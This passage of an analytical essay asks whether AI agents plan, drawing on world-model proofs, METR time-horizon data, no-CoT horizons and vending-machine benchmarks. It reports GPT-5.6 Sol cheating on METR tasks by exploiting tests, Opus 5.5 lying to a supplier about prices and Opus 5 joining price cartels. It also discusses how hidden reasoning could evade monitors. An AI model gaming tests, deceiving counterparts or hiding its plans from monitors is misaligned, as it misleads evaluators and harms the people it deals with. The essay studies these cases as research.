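The tester raises *k* from 0 and notes where the robot first switches to pushing. A perfect agent switches at 7, so the estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 70, which gives 0.695.

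If the agent is imperfect, the estimate is less precise but still informative. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. At *k* = 6 it may already push, since 35 is more than half of 65. It must still wave at 5 and must push by 8, so the switch comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.55 and 0.75.

For a true probability *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

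√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21. If *p* is 0.7 and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.20 with ten attempts and at most 0.065 with 100. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it keeps to the bound on deep enough goals.

An agent that is competent only at immediate goals may have a world model, but its choices don't reveal it. To get the door open on the next step, the robot only has to know which action is most likely to open it. If pushing and kicking work equally well, always pushing is optimal whether they open the door 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that even perfect choices about the next step can't be used to infer any limits on these probabilities.

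### How much of the theorem applies to real agents

Real agents tend to be good at some goals and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this is unavoidable for imperfect agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal. For any δ below 1, such an agent will break the bound on some goal if the goals can be deep enough. They instead check one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition. An agent that shops online might know exactly what the login button does and be wrong about pages it never needs. Their procedure compares the agent's knowledge with a probability the tester already knows, so it can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

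Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of their procedure still recovered the probabilities well. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. However, these agents were all model-based, planning with a learned world model. The experiment shows that the recovery works, but only the proof supports the claim that model-free agents must also contain world models.

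### Why a world model is not yet a plan

The theorem doesn't show that an agent plans at decision time. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The recovery uses only the agent's choices, so two systems that make the same choices give the same result, however they arrive at them. One robot might calculate the chances of both alternatives before it moves. Another might have a list of 11 first actions, with wave for *k* from 0 to 6 and push for *k* from 7 to 10. The tester would get an estimate of 0.65 from either.

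The theorem therefore also applies to a lookup table whose stored actions are good enough. It implies that the table contains information about the environment. Unless that information got there by luck, whoever or whatever filled the table must have had it first, which fits Block's view that the machine displays its programmers' intelligence. AlphaGo Zero's bare network is a milder case, since much of the information in it comes from searches during training.

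"World model" also means less in the theorem than it does for an agent like R-Max, which keeps a table of each action's outcomes and calculates with it. No entry in the robot's list gives the door's chance of opening. That probability can only be worked out from the point where the answers change, and the list doesn't help with a new kind of goal until something extracts the probability and uses it.

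In Blocksworld, the prompt states what every action does, so the model doesn't need to have learned a world model of blocks. The renaming test measures whether it can use the one it is given, which is closer to measuring planning. A stricter test would also change a rule, for example by letting the hand lift a stack of two blocks at once, and ask for a short plan. The old recipe would still produce a plan that works, but only a model that considered what the new action makes possible would find a shorter one.

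## Software agents: the length of task they can finish

A software agent is a language model with a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. Its work is less predictable than Blocksworld, where all the rules are given and every move has the expected result. The agent may have to find out why a program crashes, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken something else, which can take a person hours or days. An agent that regularly finishes such work seems to provide the behavioural evidence Dung describes, consistent success at goals over long periods.

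The best-known measure of this success is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. The time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans, so an agent with a time horizon of 12 hours could have a planning horizon of a few minutes.

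### How METR measures it

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

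The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. A METR analysis from March 2026 gives the formula, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. For an agent with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the curve predicts success on 80 per cent of attempts at a 15-minute task and 20 per cent of attempts at a four-hour task. With a β of 0.6 the curve is flatter, and the predicted success rate reaches 80 per cent only for tasks of about six minutes or less.

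METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a time horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would try things out.

An agent also cannot reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. A long task has to be a coherent piece of work that is hard to split into independent parts. METR's typical example is a long debugging job in which fixing one bug exposes others that nobody can understand without knowing about the earlier attempts.

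Without this rule, the time horizon would have almost no bearing on planning, because a long task could be a set of separate problems, where nothing the agent does in the first hour makes the tenth hour easier or harder. An early choice in a connected task can have consequences much later, so the agent has at least something to plan for.

### From one hour to the end of the scale

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, recalculated the figures for older models with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives some of these recalculated figures, along with the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

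| Model | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 0.06 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 |

METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. The January analysis found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

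Even people who followed these figures closely underestimated the growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting on 14 January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally because its confidence interval is so wide.

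The interval is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore added much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones, for its update of 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

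Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities of AI models kept growing exponentially, but that the models did less well on tasks that called for judgement. When the models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

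It isn't clear that these are failures of planning. Scoring an argument requires a sense of which objections matter, but hardly any looking ahead. Designing a test requires more, because the designer has to anticipate how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. But a design can also be useless because the question behind it is dull.

Training offers a more general explanation. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. An agent trained mainly on checkable tasks has had little opportunity to learn which early choices lead to success on tasks that are hard to check. Its sensitivity to instrumental value may therefore be good in one area and poor in another, and a single time horizon would not show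 the difference.

### Fewer slips can look like longer plans

A growing time horizon doesn't have to come from better planning. Suppose a task is a fixed list of steps, and a single mistake ruins it, as in the Tower of Hanoi tests. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the agent gets through *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Half of all runs survive for

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. With *p* at 0.99, this is 69 steps. With *p* at 0.999, it is 693. The second agent can finish tasks ten times as long, although it follows the same list and looks no further ahead. On this account, a tenfold increase in the time horizon requires only that the error rate fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

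In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) showed that a simple model fits METR's early data fairly well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord suggests that this happens because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

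Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't have to find a plan or know anything that wasn't in the prompt.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as a run went on, partly because of the model's own mistakes. Rewriting the history to include more wrong answers made the model produce more new errors. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

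This experiment shows that better execution alone can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish, but METR's time horizons may have grown for other reasons. Under METR's rule, keeping the running total would hardly count as a long task, since ten people could each add up a tenth of the numbers.

### Testing the constant failure rate

METR's results for individual tasks provide a better check. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and looked at how it did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

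METR normally runs each task six times, and on two thirds of these tasks the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If random slips caused the failures, each run should have been roughly a coin toss, and six coin tosses all agree only about 3 per cent of the time. Errors in the human timings would raise this figure, because some tasks would really be much shorter or longer than listed. But even if a typical listed time is wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, a rough calculation suggests that the runs would all agree on only about a quarter of the tasks.

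So in most cases GPT-5 could either do a particular task or not, and its success on the other tasks depended on luck. Some tasks probably contain a much harder step than others, and a defender of the step account could use this to explain the result. But then success depends on what the hardest steps require, and the number of steps explains less.

Fithian (October 2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found similar evidence by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. This conflicts with a constant failure rate per human minute, under which an agent with a 30-minute time horizon should succeed on about 95 per cent of two-minute tasks and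 50 per cent of 30-minute ones.

The 80 per cent time horizon gives a less decisive result. With a constant failure rate, it should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. METR's curve puts it at just over one hour, but the curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 per cent horizon fell to nine hours and the 80 per cent horizon rose to more than two, much closer to Ord's ratio of about a third.

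Ord's model therefore seems useful as a rule of thumb for averages, but much weaker as an explanation of why agents fail. Its problems aren't evidence of planning, though. An agent can, for example, fail a task on every attempt because it doesn't know one fact about a piece of software.

### Recovering from a failed approach

The step calculation also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1 per cent of its steps then leave a lasting mistake, so half of its runs reach 693 steps without one, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. Better recovery could therefore greatly increase an agent's time horizon.

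An agent can recover from some mistakes without planning. If it mistypes a variable name, an error message gives the line, and the agent corrects it. Recovering from a failed approach is harder. Suppose an agent decides to store a program's data in a single file, and finds after hours of work that two users can't edit it at once. It has to recognise that more small repairs won't help, trace the problem to that decision, and choose a design that avoids it. Ideally, it also works out which code it can keep. The figure *p* doesn't show how an agent does this.

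The calculation also starts from a finished list of steps. In most long tasks, the agent has to make the list itself and change it as it learns more. It must work out what to learn before committing to an approach, which parts depend on others, and when to stop improving one part. METR limits the agent's time and the amount it can write, so an agent that spends too long on a minor problem may never finish.

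Planning should help with these things, but an agent might manage many of them without looking far ahead. It could run the program, fix the first error and repeat until the tests pass. That takes skill and a record of earlier attempts, but no prediction beyond the next fix. In METR's debugging example, the agent has to look back at what it has already tried in order to understand a new problem. METR excludes separable tasks, so later steps depend on earlier ones, but the agent may not have foreseen the later steps when it took the earlier ones.

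Agents often write working code in one go, which is somewhat better evidence of planning. An agent that does this hasn't relied on trial and error, so it must have settled how the parts fit together before running the code. It may have worked this out or adapted similar code from its training data. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the exact solution, but a private task can still have a familiar structure.

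An experiment could help separate planning from execution by giving the agent an expert's plan for half of its runs on the same long tasks. If the agent's main difficulty is finding a plan, its success rate should rise sharply, but if it is execution, the plan should make little difference. The expert would need to avoid including facts the agent is missing along with the plan.

The other experiment would compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in how hard an early mistake is to undo. In one group, the agent could easily undo any choice. In the other, a wrong early choice would make the task impossible to finish, as a bad push can in Sokoban. An agent that mostly reacts to errors should do much worse in the second group. METR's curve uses only the human time, so it doesn't distinguish between the groups. It also doesn't show whether an agent gives up short-term gains for more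 important later ones, as Dung's condition requires.

### How reliable are the figures?

A time horizon depends on human timings, which are quite uncertain. In its March analysis, METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in such data probably include many whose length was overestimated, which makes the best models' time horizons look too long. METR tentatively puts this effect at about 30 per cent, but says it could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

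Failed human attempts probably bias the figures the other way. METR averages only the successful times, so if the slower half of the testers fail a task, it looks shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took these failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the time horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

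The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Removing the roughly 15 per cent of METR's tasks that are public lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

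The trend has held up better than the individual figures. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This makes sense, because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data. Fithian's result also suggests that some doublings are harder than others. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

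### When an agent cheats

The result of the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids, and it detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR usually counts runs with cheating as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

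| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as failures probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with solving problems it had avoided.

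The model's behaviour in these runs is better evidence of whether it plans than METR's scoring of them. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Such a submission is useful mainly for what it makes possible later, like pulling the informative arm in the bandit experiment. This is good evidence of minimal planning. It might even be decision-time planning, if the model predicted what the code would reveal and how it could use the information, but it could also be a habit from training on tasks with similar weaknesses. A time horizon can't distinguish between these explanations, because it reflects only whether the agent passed.

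### From test tasks to real work

Critics also doubt that time horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam estimates the best models' time horizons from their scores on other benchmarks, and gets 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

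These differences are big, but the choice of 80 per cent may exaggerate them. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If more than a fifth of the tasks were like this, no agent could reach 80 per cent, even if it planned perfectly.

METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Its human times also come from people who are new to the task. An employee who knows the project may need far less time, so the same work would count as a shorter task inside a company. This difference could explain part of Naam's gap.

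*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none of them, even the newest, met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

Real work may demand more planning than METR's tasks, because people often have to choose the goal as well as the steps. It also demands more knowledge of what colleagues want. Until someone separates the effects of planning ability and this knowledge, an agent's poor results at work are no stronger evidence against planning ability than good test results are for it.

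### Planning that leaves no text

Agents in these tests can write to themselves while they work, so some of their planning may be visible in what they write. To measure how much a model can work out without writing, researchers make it answer immediately and find how long humans take on the problems it solves half the time. They call this the "no-CoT" time horizon, because written reasoning is usually called "chain of thought".

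Time horizons measured without written reasoning are much shorter. In December 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics, and found that this kind of time horizon was doubling every nine months. The same model's time horizon was more than five hours on METR's software tasks, where it could reason in writing and use tools. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that most of what agents achieve on long tasks still depends on written reasoning and tools.

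In an earlier experiment by ryan_greenblatt, recent models solved considerably more problems when the prompt repeated the problem. The repetition adds no new information or reasoning. It probably helps by giving the model more words to process before it answers, and so more computation that nobody can read. A text can therefore help a model reason even when its content reveals nothing about the reasoning.

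In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff used a broader set of tests, called Think Fast, and found that this time horizon had doubled roughly every year. Using data up to April 2026, they expected it to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

GPT-6 Astra probably reached that level in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September, puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. The paper's range is wide because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left fewer hard problems to fit the curve to.

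The kinds of problem Astra solves matter more here than the number of minutes, because a person may need half an hour for a long multiplication that takes no planning. But Astra also improved clearly on tasks where each step needs the result of the last. In one of these, n-hop lookup, the model follows a chain of entries. If A leads to F, F to C and C to K, then three steps from A lead to K. The model can't look up C's entry until it has found C, so without writing anything down, it has to do all the steps in order within its layers.

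Predicting the consequences of an action has the same form, because the model must work out what follows from the action, and then what follows from that. A model that can follow longer chains internally could therefore do more decision-time planning without text. Following a lookup chain doesn't show that it plans, though, because the chain has only one continuation at each step, and planning also requires comparing several possible actions and choosing one. To find out whether Astra does this, researchers would need to change its internal representation of a later outcome and check whether its first action changed, as they did with Claude's rhymes.

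Ward and colleagues are concerned that hidden reasoning would make dangerous planning harder to catch. An agent that works for days could plan one part of the task internally, act, and then plan the next, so its hidden reasoning wouldn't need to contain the whole plan at once. Someone monitoring the agent would have only its actions to read, and might see a series of reasonable steps without seeing their purpose.

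Such a plan may not last once a scaffold shortens a long history to a summary. Anything the model had worked out but not written down is lost, unless it can work it out again from the summary or the unfinished work. Researchers could test this by interrupting an agent halfway through a task, replacing its history with a neutral list of facts, and checking whether it continued with the same approach. If it usually changed course, its plan had probably depended on the missing text. If it kept to the same approach, they would still have to find out whether it had reconstructed a plan or was only responding to the half-finished work.

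## Agents that run a simulated shop for a year

Dung's behavioural test asks whether a system keeps achieving its goals over long periods "to the detriment of less important short-term goals". A coding agent that works through a twelve-hour task usually has no short-term goal competing with it, so finishing the task doesn't show that the agent would put a long-term goal first.

To meet the test, an agent has to pass up a quick gain it would otherwise have pursued, for the sake of the later goal. Missing the gain isn't enough, since the agent may not have noticed it. A shop seems a good place to look for such choices, because shopkeepers constantly spend money today on goods that may sell next week.

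### Five hundred dollars and a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can stay on course through a long series of easy tasks by putting them in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers to order them and waits a few days for delivery. It instructs a second agent to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies.

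The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its net worth, which is its cash, including any still in the machine, plus its unsold stock at the wholesale price.

A formula determines how much customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a usual number of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall when the price rises. With an elasticity of 1.5, for example, a price 10 per cent above the reference would cut sales by about 15 per cent. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. Apart from the remaining stock, nothing in this calculation depends on what the agent did the day before, so the agent can find good prices by trial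 and error without looking ahead.

Most models had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, also played for five hours through a chat window. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
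| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Sonnet earned far more than the person on average. It also played for longer, but it still earned more per simulated day, roughly $14 against the person's $5. An agent that did nothing for 100 days would have $300 left, so Haiku's result may be little more than unspent starting money.

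### Why runs collapsed

Every model had runs that went wrong, often because of the same small misunderstanding. On the morning of the delivery date given in a wholesaler's email, the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods hadn't arrived yet, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have checked again in the evening.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed, then tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Haiku sent a wholesaler daily demands for its money, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages in o3-mini's worst run, the agent described its tool calls in words instead of making them.

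These failures began when the agents misjudged their current situation, which is different from failing to look ahead. But the agents also reacted badly to the mistake. An agent that had considered what would happen if it waited could have tried waiting first.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory was full and older messages were dropping out. They compared the average day each model's memory filled up with the average day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. The correlation is 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. That model's mean and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from one run.

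A high correlation still wouldn't show that full memory causes collapse. For example, a model that writes little each day takes longer to fill its memory and also gets through more days before it runs out of messages. The timing is more informative, because Haiku stopped selling an average of 24 days before its memory filled, while Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days afterwards. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. So a full memory can't be the whole explanation, though losing old messages may have contributed.

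### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, extends the simulation to a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

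Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages, as of September:

| Model | Balance after one year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

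The best models no longer tend to collapse. Andon Labs finds that they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as Astra, though no person has achieved this.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came only 12th, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Small orders can be short-sighted, because a bigger order costs more now but leaves a better margin on later sales, or they can be a sensible way to hold back cash when suppliers may cheat or close down. Fable also suspected that it was taking a test, and remembered from the benchmark's paper how the simulated customers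 work. Its caution may therefore have been a response to the test, in which case it is weak evidence of how far ahead the model plans.

### A real shop with persuasive customers

The agent's instructions in Vending-Bench 2 give it one main goal, the balance at the end of the year, and cash before then is only a means to it. Stock has instrumental value, like a train ticket, so an agent that has learned to buy it shows minimal planning. But buying stock isn't a sacrifice in Dung's sense, because the agent doesn't have to give up a short-term goal.

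When Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, the goal of making a profit competed with the goal of pleasing customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message the agent and ask for favours. *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money, partly because the agent kept granting discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It gave up a plan that served later profit to please whoever was asking. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. This is quite clear evidence that the agent failed Dung's test, at least in that setup.

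Some of its other mistakes had less to do with planning. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Selling the drink would have both pleased the customer and made a profit.

In a second phase, with newer Claude models, the weeks at a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow procedures. It had to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. The inventory system also showed what the agent had paid for each item. These changes made its decisions more prudent without requiring more foresight from the agent, because Anthropic's staff had anticipated the mistakes.

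Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another Claude agent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the manager. Futurism reports that in a similar trial at a newspaper, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying things like a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

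Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test with real businesses, shows how a short evaluation can penalise investment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent little on advertising and made no sales. Most new businesses lose money at first, so after 77 hours an agent that is investing for next year can look worse than one that does very little.

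### Foresight or a rule for reordering

A final balance doesn't show why an agent did well, as *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out. Records of individual runs are more helpful, but much of the behaviour in them could come from good habits rather than planning. In Sonnet's best run on the original benchmark, for example, the agent ordered 60 cans of Red Bull when it had 46 left and was selling six or seven a day. It had also noted that sales peaked at weekends, which the person never discovered. This was competent, but a rule to reorder whenever stock fell below about a week's sales would have led to an order at about the same time.

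The same run also included a mistake one would expect from such a rule. When the machine was running low, the agent ordered new goods instead of using those in storage. Its stock kept growing and still counted towards its net worth. Only one of Sonnet's five runs, a different one, ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Future profits were still worth just as much, but the model did not sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. This suggests that the fee had prompted it to act, although results varied too much between runs to be sure.

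It would help to know what a fixed reordering rule earns. Backlund and Petersson compared the models only with a person, and Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published a score for such a rule. Astra's average balance works out at

(15,515 − 500 + 730) / 365 ≈ $43 of profit a day before the fee,

where 730 is the year's fees. How much of this a rule could earn probably depends mainly on its suppliers and prices, since keeping a machine full is easy once those are settled. One could take both from one of Astra's runs, have a simple program reorder when stock gets low, and compare the balances. Whatever the rule failed to earn would be the most that Astra's timing had added.

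The end of the year is a better test of foresight. Suppose the rule orders $200 of drinks on day 361, they arrive on day 364, and the machine takes in $60 from them before the year ends. Because leftover stock is worth nothing in Vending-Bench 2, the order loses $140. An agent that looks ahead should run down its stock in the last weeks instead of reordering out of habit. It should also look for a second supplier while the first is still reliable. You can't tell from a yearly total whether an agent did well through these decisions or through good bargaining.

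The records contain some decisions that depend on predicting how another party will react. Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 for a soda and had asked unsuccessfully for a lower price. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs gives another example, in which the model works out target prices in its written reasoning and then invents a price history to support them. This may well be decision-time planning, but it extends only a few emails ahead, and the model could have learned the bluff from text, since it is common in human bargaining.

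Opus 5.5 also gave up possible profits. In a version of the benchmark where several agents compete, it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. This restraint doesn't meet Dung's condition, because a cartel could have raised Opus 5.5's final balance too.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

Psychologists studying animals have a stricter standard, the Bischof-Köhler test, which an animal passes if it acts for a need it will have tomorrow instead of one it has today. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes a 2007 experiment in which Raby and colleagues applied this idea to scrub-jays, birds that store spare food and return for it later. Eight jays learned that one of two rooms always had breakfast and the other never did. During this phase they got only powdered food, which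 they couldn't store, so no bird could learn that storing food in a particular room was useful.

Then, on a single evening and without warning, the researchers gave whole pieces of food to the jays, which had already eaten their fill. The jays stored an average of about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about five in the other. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes another experiment, in which the type of breakfast depended on the room. According to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, jays in such experiments tend to store each food where it would otherwise be missing.

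The scrub-jay experiment is better evidence of foresight than a year of shop accounts, because its design rules out present hunger and past reward as explanations for the birds' choice of room. Dung lists scrub-jays only as an example of minimal planning, but if the birds pictured the next morning, they did more than plan minimally.

Not everyone accepts this interpretation. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that scrub-jays naturally tend to store food even if they never benefit from it. In that study, the birds stored food in trays that they could revisit after 1, 25 or 49 hours, and they showed no preference. Either they liked all the delays equally or they didn't represent the delays at all. The tendency to store food doesn't by itself explain why scrub-jays favoured the room without breakfast, but they could have done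 so without thinking about tomorrow if they simply stored more food wherever it had been missing in the past.

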